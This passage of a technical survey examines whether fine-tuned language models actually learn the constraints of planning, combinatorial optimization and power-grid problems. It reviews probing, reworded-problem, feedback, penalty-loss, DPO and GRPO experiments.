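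A second test measured how often the model gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one. Emami and colleagues also tested larger problems, with more blocks but the same rules. A model that plans from the rules should still solve many of them. The results depended heavily on the plans used for training.

| Training plans | Allowed actions all rated above forbidden ones (3–5 blocks) | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks |
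|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random allowed actions | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions, no repeated states | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Plans from a solver | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

The model with the best probabilities on familiar problems did worst on larger ones. This can happen because a model trained on a solver's plans learns to give a low probability to any action that does not help, even if the rules allow it. A low score on the probability test therefore does not show that a model has not learned the rules.

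On the larger problems, the probes still separated allowed actions from forbidden ones in all three models, including the one trained on random actions. That model never reached a goal, but between 51% and 72% of its plans, depending on the number of blocks, contained no forbidden action. The small Qwen model failed in much the same way in Rover and Briefcase.

A model's activations may contain information that plays no part in its answer. One way to test this is to alter the activations so that the probe classifies a forbidden action as allowed, then check whether the model becomes more likely to choose that action. Emami and colleagues did not run this test, and they say it is unclear whether the models use these representations to plan. Probing the original model in the same way would also help show how much of the information came from fine-tuning.

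### The same problem in unfamiliar words

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, described the same optimization problems in several ways. One problem was graph coloring, where the aim is to use as few colors as possible while giving connected nodes different colors. In an everyday version, a teacher divides students into groups without putting friends together. In an inverted version, *unconnected* nodes must have different colors, and the researchers swapped the connected and unconnected pairs so that the same coloring was still the best answer.

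A model that works from the constraints should do about equally well on all of these versions, while one that recalls a textbook method should do worse when the wording hides the problem or reverses a rule. When the prompt included an example with worked reasoning, GPT-4o solved 60.0% of the textbook coloring problems, 55.3% of the everyday ones and 0.7% of the inverted ones. The share of its answers that broke a constraint rose from 37.3% in the textbook version to 94.7% in the inverted one.

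Simple misreading explains little of this. Across the study's three problem types, only about 10% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been right for the original version. The extra work that inversion adds can't fully explain it either. The prompt lists the connected pairs, so the model has to work out which pairs are missing, but Duchnowski and colleagues also wrote inverted problems in everyday language that require the same work, and GPT-4o solved between 14.0% and 47.3% of those. The textbook wording itself must have hurt the model once the rule changed.

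The effect was much smaller for the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. GPT-4o solved 50.0% of the textbook versions and 45.3% of the inverted ones. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solved every textbook coloring problem but only 38.0% of the inverted ones. That drop is harder to interpret because R1 may have been using the right rule but run out of space. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's unsuccessful attempts to solve problems directly, and in 93 of them it had reached the length limit before settling on an answer.

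Changing a rule without keeping the answer fixed gives less precise evidence. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to familiar planning problems, such as a requirement to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. This roughly halved the success rate of four reasoning models. The models may have been relying on memorized plans, but the new rule could also have made the problems harder for anyone.

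### Telling the model what went wrong

A model can choose the right method and still carry it out badly. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, tried to separate these failures on numerical problems, which are closer to optimal power flow than stacking blocks is. Their main task divides a power budget $P$ among $K$ radio channels to get the highest total data rate. The best allocation to channel $i$ is

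$$x_i = \max(\mu - f_i,\, 0)$$

where $f_i$ measures how noisy the channel is and $\mu$ is a common level, set so that the allocations add up to $P$. Engineers call this water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a container with an uneven floor.

One answer from OpenAI's o4-mini, for 150 channels and a budget of 60, failed the budget check because its allocations added up to 60.448. Four of them were 0.595, 0.0835, 0.6618 and 0.7147. The correct values were 0.5906, 0.0790, 0.6574 and 0.7102, so each was too high by about 0.0045. A slightly wrong $\mu$ would produce this pattern. The model had apparently found the right rule and miscalculated one number, though the prompt had helped by explaining that balanced levels give a higher total rate.

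Guo and Bereyhi then let the models try again. After each failure, a program reported the problem, such as a total over budget or a list of the wrong length. The task and the model stayed the same. A model that understands the structure but makes arithmetic mistakes should be able to use this feedback, while a model with the wrong method should have more trouble reaching the best answer.

With one attempt, o4-mini gave valid answers to about half of the problems with 90 channels. With up to five attempts, its share of valid answers stayed above half through 130 channels. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed above half through 170 channels with one attempt, and above 90% at 200 channels with up to five. Feedback also raised the share of valid answers that were optimal.

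These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because making five attempts raises the chance of success even without feedback. A model that succeeds half the time on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time. Guo and Bereyhi did not compare their results with five attempts without feedback. On the larger problems, the most common error was a list of the wrong length, which is weak evidence of whether the model understood the optimization.

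Accuracy also depended on the solution method. When the goal was to maximize data rate per unit of power, o4-mini found the optimum in only about 3% of single attempts with 40 channels. The standard algorithm solves this problem as a series of water-filling problems.

In a third task, Gemini had to find the point closest to a given target that satisfied an equality and some inequalities. With up to five attempts and a tolerance of 0.001 on the equality, the share of valid answers fell from 93.3% for 30 variables to 13.3% for 60. A looser tolerance raised the share, but adding variables still reduced it about as steeply. Most valid answers were also optimal, which suggests that Gemini usually searched for the right point but had trouble meeting the equality precisely. However, the valid answers may have come from the easier problems.

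### Which tests the power-grid models have had

Bernier and colleagues ran only one of these tests on their fine-tuned models, the N-1 shift, which changes the grid but keeps the answer format. A score of zero was informative for Belcamino and colleagues because the same model had scored 82.9% on familiar problems. The grid models already failed nearly every balance check on intact grids, so their further drop after the shift is equally consistent with copied values, memorized solutions and poor arithmetic.

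The table lists tests that could separate a model that applies the power-flow equations imperfectly from one that returns typical values.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | If the model applies the equations imperfectly | If it returns typical values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the buses | Order of the buses in the prompt | The grid and its solution | Each bus keeps roughly the same voltage | Voltages stay with the old positions |
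| Change one load | One number in the prompt | The rest of the problem | The answer shifts roughly as the solver's does | The answer barely changes |
| Use an unseen grid | Buses and lines | The physical laws and the format | Mismatches stay moderate | Values resemble those of the training grid |
| Report the mismatches | Information about the last answer | The problem and the model | Mismatches shrink over several attempts | No steady improvement |
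| Vary the tolerance | The threshold for passing | The answers | Many buses pass at a modest tolerance | Many buses fail until the tolerance is close to the size of the loads |

Renumbering the buses would probably be the most informative test, because the two explanations predict different values at particular buses. If the model gives bus 5's usual voltage to whichever bus is now fifth in the list, it has learned positions. If its answers are bad everywhere, the new order itself may have caused the errors, and researchers would need to fine-tune a second model on shuffled grids. Shuffling would make position useless as a clue, much as changing the labels in every example made names useless in the planning experiment.

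Varying the tolerance would be the easiest test, since it needs only the answers the models have already given. It would show whether a typical mismatch is 1 MW or 50 MW, but a small mismatch would not prove that the model uses the equations. If the mismatches were reported back to these models, the results would be harder to interpret. Fine-tuning taught the models to answer in one step, so they might ignore the feedback even if they could calculate power flows.

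A researcher could try using a probe to decode the power flow on a line from the model's activations before it writes the voltages. If the probe succeeded, the researcher could change those activations to represent a different flow. If the voltages then changed in the direction the equations predict, that would be direct evidence that the model uses power flow to produce its answer.

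## Which constraints supervised fine-tuning does teach

Supervised fine-tuning sometimes improves feasibility. A small language model trained on solved examples satisfied every constraint in every test answer on some problems, but on others it broke at least one constraint about half the time, or almost always. Comparing these problems gives some idea of what made power balance hard for the grid models.

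### Seven problems, one training recipe

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison, in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*. They studied seven combinatorial problems that require selecting or ordering listed items. For each problem, they generated 500,000 random examples, solved them with specialized software and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA to write the solutions. The training answers gave the final solution and its value, such as the length of a route, without any working. Training used the ordinary token loss, as in the power-grid experiment.

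The table gives the share of answers that satisfied every constraint, measured before reinforcement learning. This is a stricter measure than the pooled score in the power-grid study.

| Problem | What a feasible answer must do | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | Untuned Qwen2.5 72B | Best of ten untuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-shop scheduling | list every job once | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Job-shop scheduling | list every job once per machine, in orders that don't deadlock | 100% | 53% | 53% |
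| Vertex cover | include at least one end of every edge in a graph | 98% | 5% | 47% |
| Traveling salesman | visit every city once and return to the start | 89% | 20% | 91% |
| Independent set | include no two connected nodes | 80% | 14% | 82% |
| Capacitated vehicle routing | serve every customer once without overloading a vehicle | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Orienteering | collect prizes along a route within a distance limit | 54% | 32% | 80% |

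Jiang and colleagues do not report results for an untuned Qwen2.5 7B, so the closest baseline is a model from the same family with ten times as many weights. The untuned models' prompts also included a random feasible solution, which a model could have copied to score 100%. Some models with high scores in the last column gave very poor solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini gave feasible traveling-salesman routes 91% of the time, but they were on average about four times as long as the best ones.

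Even against these generous baselines, fine-tuning clearly taught the model some constraints. The fine-tuned model's vertex covers were feasible 98% of the time, compared with 47% for the best untuned model, and its job-shop schedules were feasible 100% of the time, compared with 53%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not always produce the flat result seen in the power-grid study.

Vehicle routing looks more like the power grid, in that the answers moved much closer to the solver's without becoming feasible more often. The fine-tuned model's feasible routes were only 6% longer than the reference routes, while the untuned 72B model's were 181% longer, but the two models produced feasible routes about equally often. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and the untuned model's prompt included the solution.

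Jiang and colleagues got mostly similar results when they fine-tuned two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Flow-shop schedules were always feasible and vertex covers nearly always, while orienteering routes were feasible only 51% and 56% of the time. The main exception was job-shop scheduling, where 99% of Gemma's schedules were feasible but only 69% of Llama's. All these figures are the best of three runs, so typical rates may be a little lower.

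### Budgets with no room for error

In orienteering and vehicle routing, the answer has to keep a running total under a limit. Jiang and colleagues examined the infeasible answers to 300 instances of these two problems and the independent set problem. Most broke the constraint only slightly, for example with a route that was a little too long or a vehicle loaded slightly over capacity.

They call the model "over-greedy", meaning that it breaks the constraint in pursuit of a better objective. But the model may not be pursuing the objective, because the token loss contains no term for it and training never directly rewarded a larger prize or a shorter route. A simpler explanation is that the best solutions usually lie close to the limit, so a small copying error can exceed it. Suppose the distance limit is 1,000 and the solver's route has a length of 995. A model that copies the route almost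 perfectly, but makes one stop that adds 10, produces an infeasible route of length 1,005. If the solver's route had been 900 long, the same mistake would have kept it within the limit.

Approximate numbers can still satisfy inequalities, as noted earlier, when the reference answer has slack, as most voltages do. But when the reference uses almost the whole budget, an inequality leaves about as little room for error toward the limit as an equality does.

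The two budgets require different arithmetic. Vehicle loads are sums of whole numbers between 1 and 10, all stated in the prompt. Route lengths are sums of distances, but the prompt gives only the distances from each city to its two nearest neighbors, so the model must calculate any others from coordinates. Even so, the feasibility rates differ by only five points, possibly because vehicle routing also requires serving each customer exactly once. If the model met that requirement as often as it did in the traveling-salesman problem, and independently of the loads, it would have respected vehicle capacities in about two-thirds of its answers.

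### How the answer format changes the task

The perfect job-shop score is partly due to the answer format. Each job has to visit the machines in a given order, and the answer lists only the order in which each machine processes the jobs. A program can then calculate the start times, so the model never has to add up durations, and two jobs cannot overlap on a machine.

The orders can still deadlock. Suppose job 1 must visit machine A before machine B, and job 2 must visit B before A. If the schedule puts job 2 first on A and job 1 first on B, neither job can start. An easy way to avoid this is to use the same job order on every machine, though the schedule may be slow. The fine-tuned Qwen model's schedules took 11% longer than the reference on average, the largest gap of the seven problems.

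In *Starjob*, Abgaryan, Harutyunyan and Cazenave (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 120,000 job-shop problems to write the times as well, with each step written as a sum. If a job starts at time 78 and takes 105 units, the answer contains "78+105 -> 183", and the next job on that machine can start at 183. They report that leaving out the sums often led to infeasible schedules. They give no feasibility rates for either format, and their tests kept the best feasible schedule out of 20 attempts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

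Writing the sums spreads the calculation over many tokens. Each addition is small, and its result is in the text for the model to use in the next one. The orienteering training answers, however, listed only the stops and then the total prize. Adding the distance covered so far after each stop would be an easy way to test whether the model exceeds the limit because it fails to track the total distance.

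The solved grids are also in the less favorable format, but the working would be harder to write out for a grid than for a schedule. Each time in a schedule depends only on earlier times, so the model can write them in order, whereas every voltage in a grid depends on its neighbors' voltages, including those the model has not yet written.

### Recognizing a solvable problem without solving it

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* whether a model could also learn to recognize problems that have no solution. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples for each type of problem. About half had a solution, and the rest provably had none. The model had to answer "yes" and give a solution, or answer "no".

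The main problem, minor embedding, comes from quantum annealers, which are optimization devices whose hardware units each connect to only a few neighbors. The task is to fit one graph into another by representing each node of the first as a chain of up to three connected hardware units. Chains cannot share units, and if two nodes are connected in the first graph, their chains must be directly linked. The second problem is 3-coloring, graph coloring with only three colors.

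| Problem | Correct yes-or-no verdict | Valid solution, one attempt | Valid solution, best of eight | Valid solution, untuned GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor embedding | 98.5% | 11.2% | 23.4% | 31.2% |
| 3-coloring | 83.1% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The first column covers all problems, and the others cover only those with a solution. In both cases the model was far better at judging whether a solution existed than at producing one. The paper's headline accuracy of 99.9% for minor embedding is for judging whether a solution exists, with eight attempts per problem. The paper reports no figures for the same Llama model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the training improved its solutions.

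The model may have based its verdicts on simple features of the graphs. The prompt lists the edges, and a graph with many edges is less likely to be 3-colorable and harder to fit into the hardware. When Wang and colleagues switched to new kinds of graphs for minor embedding, the model still recognized 99.8% of the solvable problems but only 75.6% of the unsolvable ones. One would expect this drop from a rule fitted to the density of the training graphs, although a better rule might also transfer imperfectly.

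Wang and colleagues tried a third problem, coloring a graph with as few colors as possible. The fine-tuned model's colorings violated the constraint on 3.9% of edges, compared with 17.0% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. But 10.1% of its colorings were fully valid, compared with 22.2% for GPT-5.2. A single conflict makes a coloring invalid, and in a graph with 300 edges, a violation rate of 3.9% means about 12 conflicts.

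### Ordering constraints by what a check demands

For the models trained on solved examples, the table sorts the constraints by the work needed to check them, which is one way to make sense of these results. The power-grid figure is the upper bound for the fine-tuned models on the intact 14- and 30-bus grids, with solved examples in the prompt.

| What a check demands | Problems | Feasible answers |
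|---|---|---|
| Each item appears exactly once | flow shop, traveling salesman | 100%, 89% |
| No conflict between connected items | vertex cover, independent set, 3-coloring | 98%, 80%, 2% |
| A running total stays under a limit | vehicle routing, orienteering | 59%, 54% |
| Coupled nonlinear equations hold at every bus | optimal power flow | at most 4% |

Job-shop scheduling does not fit neatly into any row, because checking for deadlock means following chains of jobs across machines. Qwen solved it every time, although by this measure it should have been one of the harder problems.

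In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the ordering predicts the broad pattern fairly well. The two budget problems have the lowest rates for all three fine-tuned models. But the ordering predicts poorly within its categories, and two pairs of problems show why.

Flow-shop scheduling and the traveling-salesman problem both require a list that contains each item exactly once. The flow-shop problems had 5 to 20 jobs, and the traveling-salesman problems had 10 to 100 cities. If the model made errors at a constant rate per item, a feasibility rate of 89% on 55-city routes would imply about one error per 470 items. At that error rate, about 97% of lists of 12 or 13 jobs would be feasible. Length alone could explain most of the difference in feasibility.

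Vertex cover and independent set are an even closer pair. A set of nodes is a vertex cover exactly when the nodes left out of it form an independent set. Jiang and colleagues also generated the graphs for both problems in the same way, so the constraint checks are equivalent. Yet all three fine-tuned models scored 11 to 18 points higher on vertex cover. This may be because the models included too many nodes more often than too few, since an extra node can invalidate an independent set but never a vertex cover.

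That suggests considering not only how much work a constraint takes to check, but also whether it has a safe side on which to err. Vertex cover has one, since adding nodes can only help satisfy the constraint. A route planner can stay well below the distance limit, though it may collect a smaller prize. Power balance has no safe side, because too much generation breaks it just as too little does. Training a model to match the solver doesn't particularly encourage it to err on the safe side, but its errors can fall there by chance.

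### Frontier models without fine-tuning

*ConstraintBench*, from February 2026, offers a different check on the ordering. It tested six frontier models on 200 problems from ten areas of business planning, such as choosing which warehouses to open. None was fine-tuned for the task or had access to a solver, but most could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro had the highest share of feasible answers, at 65.0%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview the lowest, at 44.5%. Newer models have since replaced all six, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The differences between problem types are more useful here.

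| Area | Average feasibility, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% |
| Production mix | 83.3% |
| Order fulfillment | 79.2% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% |
| Portfolio optimization | 66.7% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% |
| Project planning | 8.3% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% |

Facility location was the easiest area, even though it requires running totals because each warehouse has a limited capacity. The models' plans also seem to have been conservative. The feasible ones typically cost 9.4% more than the optimum, and none came within 0.1% of it. In orienteering, by contrast, the fine-tuned models' answers were close to optimal but often slightly over the limit.

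Crew assignment also involves little more than adding up hours, but the models gave only one feasible answer in 120 attempts. Every task needs enough hours from qualified workers, and the workload has to be balanced between them, so fixing one shortage can create another. *ConstraintBench* attributes the difficulty to these interactions. If that is right, coupled constraints can make a model fail even when the arithmetic is easy, which supports placing power balance at the bottom of the ordering.

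Some of the other low scores may have more to do with notation. In project planning, nearly every answer made tasks too short. A model that counts the final period as part of a task, when the checker does not, would make this error every time. In bin packing, models often referred to bins that did not exist, such as "b2-1", which could be an attempt to use a second copy of bin b2. *ConstraintBench* classes the first error as a misunderstanding of the problem's structure and the second as an invented name. Either way, these errors are weak evidence of how well the models can satisfy a constraint they have read correctly.

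### What the ordering leaves open

Independent set and 3-coloring both forbid conflicts between connected nodes, but the fine-tuned models succeeded 80% of the time on independent set and 2% on 3-coloring. Jiang and colleagues used 50 times as many training examples as Wang and colleagues, and their graphs had at most 100 nodes instead of 300. The problems also differ in that a model can avoid conflicts in independent set by leaving nodes out, while 3-coloring requires a color for every node. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap in success rates.

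Problem size affected feasibility on independent set. After the reinforcement-learning stage, the model gave feasible answers to 83% of the problems in the main test but only 52% of those with 70 to 100 nodes. *FrontierOR* (2026) found a similar decline on a different task, in which models write optimization programs and the programs produce feasible solutions less often as problems grow.

However, length does not explain the failures on small grids well. A solution for the 14-bus grid has 38 numbers, while a job-shop schedule for 20 jobs on 20 machines has 400 entries. The grid problems also vary less, because the intact grids differ only in their loads, while every orienteering problem has new coordinates and prizes. Bernier and colleagues also tried a larger model, and it did not help.

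The amount of training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. The 2025 power-grid study used 65,000 solved problems, about an eighth as many as Jiang and colleagues used for each of their problem types. A fair test would be to fine-tune the same model on 10,000, 65,000 and 500,000 examples of both a grid problem and a combinatorial one.

The grid is also the only problem in the ordering whose answers are continuous numbers. A model can name exactly the right city, but the voltages it writes are almost always slightly off. Such small errors need not make a solution infeasible. *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned 7B model reached 97% to 99% feasibility on problems with continuous variables, compared with 78% to 94% for the untuned reasoning models GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Haiku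 4.5 Thinking. Those problems are convex, so the average of two feasible solutions is also feasible. A model can therefore stay within the constraints by blending solutions it has seen, which generally does not work for AC power flow.

Precise equalities may be difficult even in problems without a grid, as untuned Gemini's trouble with one in Guo and Bereyhi's tests suggests. A linear version of the grid problem could help separate this difficulty from the difficulty of solving nonlinear equations. Engineers often use a linear approximation called DC power flow, which sets every voltage magnitude to 1 and ignores reactive power and losses. Each bus still has a balance equation that ties its angle to those of its neighbors. If a model fine-tuned on this version still failed almost every balance check, the nonlinear terms could not be the main obstacle, but they probably would be if it passed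 most checks at the same tolerance.

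## Putting the constraints into the training signal

The ordinary loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no term for the constraints. To make training depend on them directly, researchers have added a penalty to the loss, ranked pairs of answers with a physical check, or rewarded the model for each constraint it satisfies. All three methods need a program that can check an answer, but they differ in how the result affects the model's weights.

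### A penalty added to the loss

Christou, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4DistReconfig*, worked on distribution networks, the local grids that carry power from a substation to customers. Some lines have switches, and the task is to choose which lines to open so that the network wastes as little power as possible. The lines that stay closed must connect every bus without forming a loop. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on solved networks with 33, 69 and 84 buses, using the loss

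$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{subgraph}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{subconfig}}$$

The first penalty counts loops. The second is the number of disconnected pieces minus one, and the third counts opened lines that the solver would have left closed. The weights $\lambda$ set the strength of each penalty. An unreadable answer gets the maximum value on all three penalties.

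With Llama 2 7B and an early prompt, 481 of 500 test answers were improper. The number fell to 331 with more detailed instructions, to 208 with the new loss, and to 24 with ten passes through the training data. But "improper" mostly means that a program could not read the answer, and Christou and colleagues say that the better prompts had already dealt with loops and disconnected pieces. The figures therefore don't show that the penalties taught the model to avoid either problem.

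It is also unclear how the penalties could have affected training. According to the appendix to *LLM4DistReconfig*, a program extracts the opened lines from the model's text, builds the resulting graph and counts its loops and pieces. Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, and a count made from finished text has no slope, so adding it changes the reported loss but not the weight updates. If the code follows the published formula, the drop from 331 to 208 must have another cause, such as chance differences between training runs.

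The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B models produced no loops on any network and almost no disconnected pieces on the three networks they had trained on. On an unseen 136-bus network, their answers averaged 2.5 to 5.7 extra pieces, and 174 to 456 of 500 answers were improper, depending on how long the model had trained.

The reported counts of wrongly opened lines are 5 for the 33- and 69-bus networks, 13 for the 84-bus network and 21 for the 136-bus network. These counts are hard to interpret because they equal the number of lines that must be open in the standard version of each network. Either the model chose every line wrongly or the counts measure something else.

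### Preference pairs ranked by a power-flow check

*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) describes a method in which the check does affect the weights. When wildfire risk is high, utilities switch off some lines, and operators can open a few more to redirect power and keep more customers supplied. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to choose up to three extra lines to open on a 118-bus grid. In the first stage, the model imitated a solver that used the linear DC approximation.

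For the second stage, the model wrote several plans for each scenario. An AC power-flow program then calculated the voltages for each plan $y$ and scored them:

$$V_{\text{pen}}(y) = \kappa \sum_i \max\left(\big||V_i(y)| - 1\big| - v_{\text{db}},\ 0\right)^p$$

Here $v_{\text{db}}$ is the largest deviation from 1 per unit that carries no penalty, and $\kappa$ and $p$ set the size and shape of the penalty. A plan got a large fixed penalty if the program found no solution for it. When two plans for a scenario $x$ differed by enough, the better one became $y^+$ and the worse one $y^-$.

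The model then trained on 440 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}\right]\right), \qquad \Delta = \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

$\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference for the model before this stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the start $\Delta = \Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so each pair has a loss of about 0.69. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 once $\Delta$ has grown by 10. The power-flow program only determines which answer is $y^+$. The slope comes from the model's probabilities, which avoids the problem with the loop counts.

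The power-flow program failed to find a solution for 50.0% of the original model's plans. The failure rate fell to 6.7% after supervised fine-tuning and was still 6.7% after DPO, so the whole improvement came from imitation, before training used the AC check. A small neural network trained on the same solved scenarios did slightly better, at 3.3%. These rates would be consistent with 15, 2, 2 and 1 failures in a test set of 30 scenarios, which would be too few scenarios to show a small difference between the methods.

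DPO did lower the median voltage penalty on scenarios where all the trained models succeeded. But Chehade and Zhu set $v_{\text{db}}$ to zero in this comparison, so even voltages well within normal limits added to the penalty. The plotted penalties run from about 0.5 to 0.8 summed over all 118 buses, or roughly 0.005 per unit per bus on average. DPO therefore seems to have slightly flattened voltages that were already mostly acceptable.

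Supervised fine-tuning probably helped more here than in the power-grid study because the task was easier. The model named a few lines and a conventional program worked out the voltages, so the model never had to write numbers that balanced. Preference pairs could still be useful for full OPF answers, because one infeasible answer can be better than another. An answer with a 5 MW mismatch and one with a 50 MW mismatch form a usable pair even though both fail.

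### A reward for satisfied constraints

Bernier and colleagues rewarded their reasoning models for satisfying constraints, using the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. The reward was

$$R = r_{\text{json}} + r_{\text{CS}}$$

where $r_{\text{json}}$ is 0.5 for valid JSON and $r_{\text{CS}}$ is the fraction of constraint checks passed. The table gives the share of power-balance checks passed by the two models for which the paper lists results after GRPO.

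| Grid | Model | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, N-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | DeepSeek R1 Qwen3 8B | 7.5% | 6.25% | 3.19% |
| 14 buses | DeepSeek R1 Llama 3.1 8B | 3.94% | 1.37% | 0.83% |
| 30 buses | DeepSeek R1 Qwen3 8B | 11.7% | 12.5% | 9.71% |
| 30 buses | DeepSeek R1 Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 24.6% | 17.8% |

The Llama-based model more than doubled its balance rate on 30 buses, but on 14 buses its already low rate fell by about two-thirds. After training, it balanced an average of 7.4 of the 30 buses in each readable answer. The constant, no-power answer would balance only four, so it can't explain the result alone. The model also kept most of the gain in the N-1 scenarios, where a component is removed, passing 17.8% of balance checks.

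The Qwen-based model barely changed on 30 buses, even though it started with a slightly higher balance rate. The reward produced a large gain in one of four comparisons, which shows that it can improve power balance but not that it does so reliably.

They also do not show that reinforcement learning works better than supervised fine-tuning, because the two methods were applied to different models. A fair comparison would train the same model both ways. It would also include a run that rewarded only valid JSON, to test whether the constraint reward caused the gain.

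### How much the reward depends on power balance

A model can earn most of this reward without balancing anything. On the 14-bus grid, an answer that passes all 14 voltage and 5 generator checks but no balance checks earns

$$0.5 + \frac{19}{33} \approx 1.08$$

out of a possible 1.5. Each bus it then balances adds only 0.03. Balancing all 14 would add 0.42, which is less than the 0.5 for valid JSON. The same answer would earn 1.05 on the 30-bus grid and 1.09 on the 118-bus grid.

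GRPO partly makes up for the small steps because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If three of four answers earn 1.08 and the fourth earns slightly more by also balancing one bus, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, as large as if it had balanced every bus. But a group of tied answers still produces no update. In a simulation by Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*), GRPO learned easy problems but made no progress on hard ones, where sampling rarely produced a correct answer.

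Formatting errors can also hide an improvement in balance. If one of the three answers that balanced nothing is instead unreadable and scores 0, the answer that balanced a bus gets an advantage of 0.62 and the other two get 0.56. Training then reinforces all three by nearly the same amount, so it mainly teaches the model to write valid JSON.

Tied groups would leave the balance rate unchanged, so they can't explain its fall on 14 buses, but the overall reward might. The Llama-based model's voltage pass rate rose from 98.4% to 99.9%, which offset part of the loss in balance. By the formula, $r_{\text{CS}}$ fell by only about 0.004. Since a readable answer was worth about 1.08, raising the share of readable answers by half a percentage point would have offset that drop. The paper reports that GRPO did improve readability, so the average reward may have risen while power balance got worse.

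This explanation is an inference from the reward formula and the final pass rates. Bernier and colleagues do not report how many groups tied or how much each part of the reward varied during training. A direct test would record both, then train the same model from the same starting point with a different reward. An answer would have to be valid JSON and respect the limits to earn any reward, but meeting those requirements alone would earn nothing. The reward would then rise smoothly as the power mismatch shrank. If balance improved much more with this reward, the original reward was probably limiting the model. If balance barely changed, the model probably could not find better answers by sampling.

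In the second case, the model might need help finding better answers to learn from. Phan and colleagues reveal part of the reference solution as a hint when every attempt fails, and reveal more if the model keeps failing. They keep a hinted answer only if it gets a higher reward than every unaided one, then train the model to produce it from the original prompt, without the hint. For a power grid, the hint could be the correct voltages at some of the buses.

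### A reward that fixed small violations

A feasibility reward worked much better on the routing problems that Jiang and colleagues studied. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models with GRPO on at most 3,200 more examples. A readable answer earned

$$R = \omega_0 + \sum_i \omega_i c_i + \frac{\alpha}{1 + \text{gap}}$$

and an unreadable one earned nothing. Each $c_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if it does not, and the weights $\omega_i$ set the importance of each constraint. The gap is how much worse the answer is than the solver's, and an infeasible answer earns nothing from the last term.

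| Problem | Feasible, SFT | Feasible, SFT and GRPO | Average gap, SFT | Average gap, SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering | 54% | 92% | 2.32% | 4.25% |
| Vehicle routing | 59% | 80% | 6.02% | 8.27% |
| Traveling salesman | 89% | 91% | 2.30% | 2.32% |
| Independent set | 80% | 83% | 1.71% | 1.34% |
| Vertex cover | 98% | 98% | 2.41% | 2.39% |

The gains were largest in orienteering and vehicle routing, the two problems where SFT models had often gone slightly over a limit. After GRPO, routes tended to stay further below the distance limit and vehicle loads further below capacity. The reward encourages this because a feasible route that collects 5% less prize than the best one loses only about 5% of $\alpha$, while a route slightly over the limit loses all of $\alpha$ and the weight of the violated constraint.

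The average gap covers only feasible answers, so it can grow after GRPO even if existing solutions get no worse. Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to problems that the model had previously failed to solve, and the figures are compatible with that. If the 54% of orienteering answers that were already feasible kept their average gap, the newly feasible ones would have an average gap of about 7%. The equivalent figure for vehicle routing is about 15%.

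These models also had an easier starting point than the grid models. About half of their answers were already feasible, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. The model only had to shorten a route or lighten a load to satisfy the constraint. Power balance is violated by either too much or too little generation, and the grid models rarely, if ever, produced a fully feasible answer to reinforce.

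### Whether supervised fine-tuning only memorizes

Bernier and colleagues connect their results to a wider claim that supervised fine-tuning encourages pattern matching. They cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Other tests changed the city or the color of the cards.

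The researchers first gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either method, using equal computing power for each. The table gives success rates, except for the navigation test with new direction words, where it gives the share of correct steps.

| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with new values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
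| Navigation with new direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
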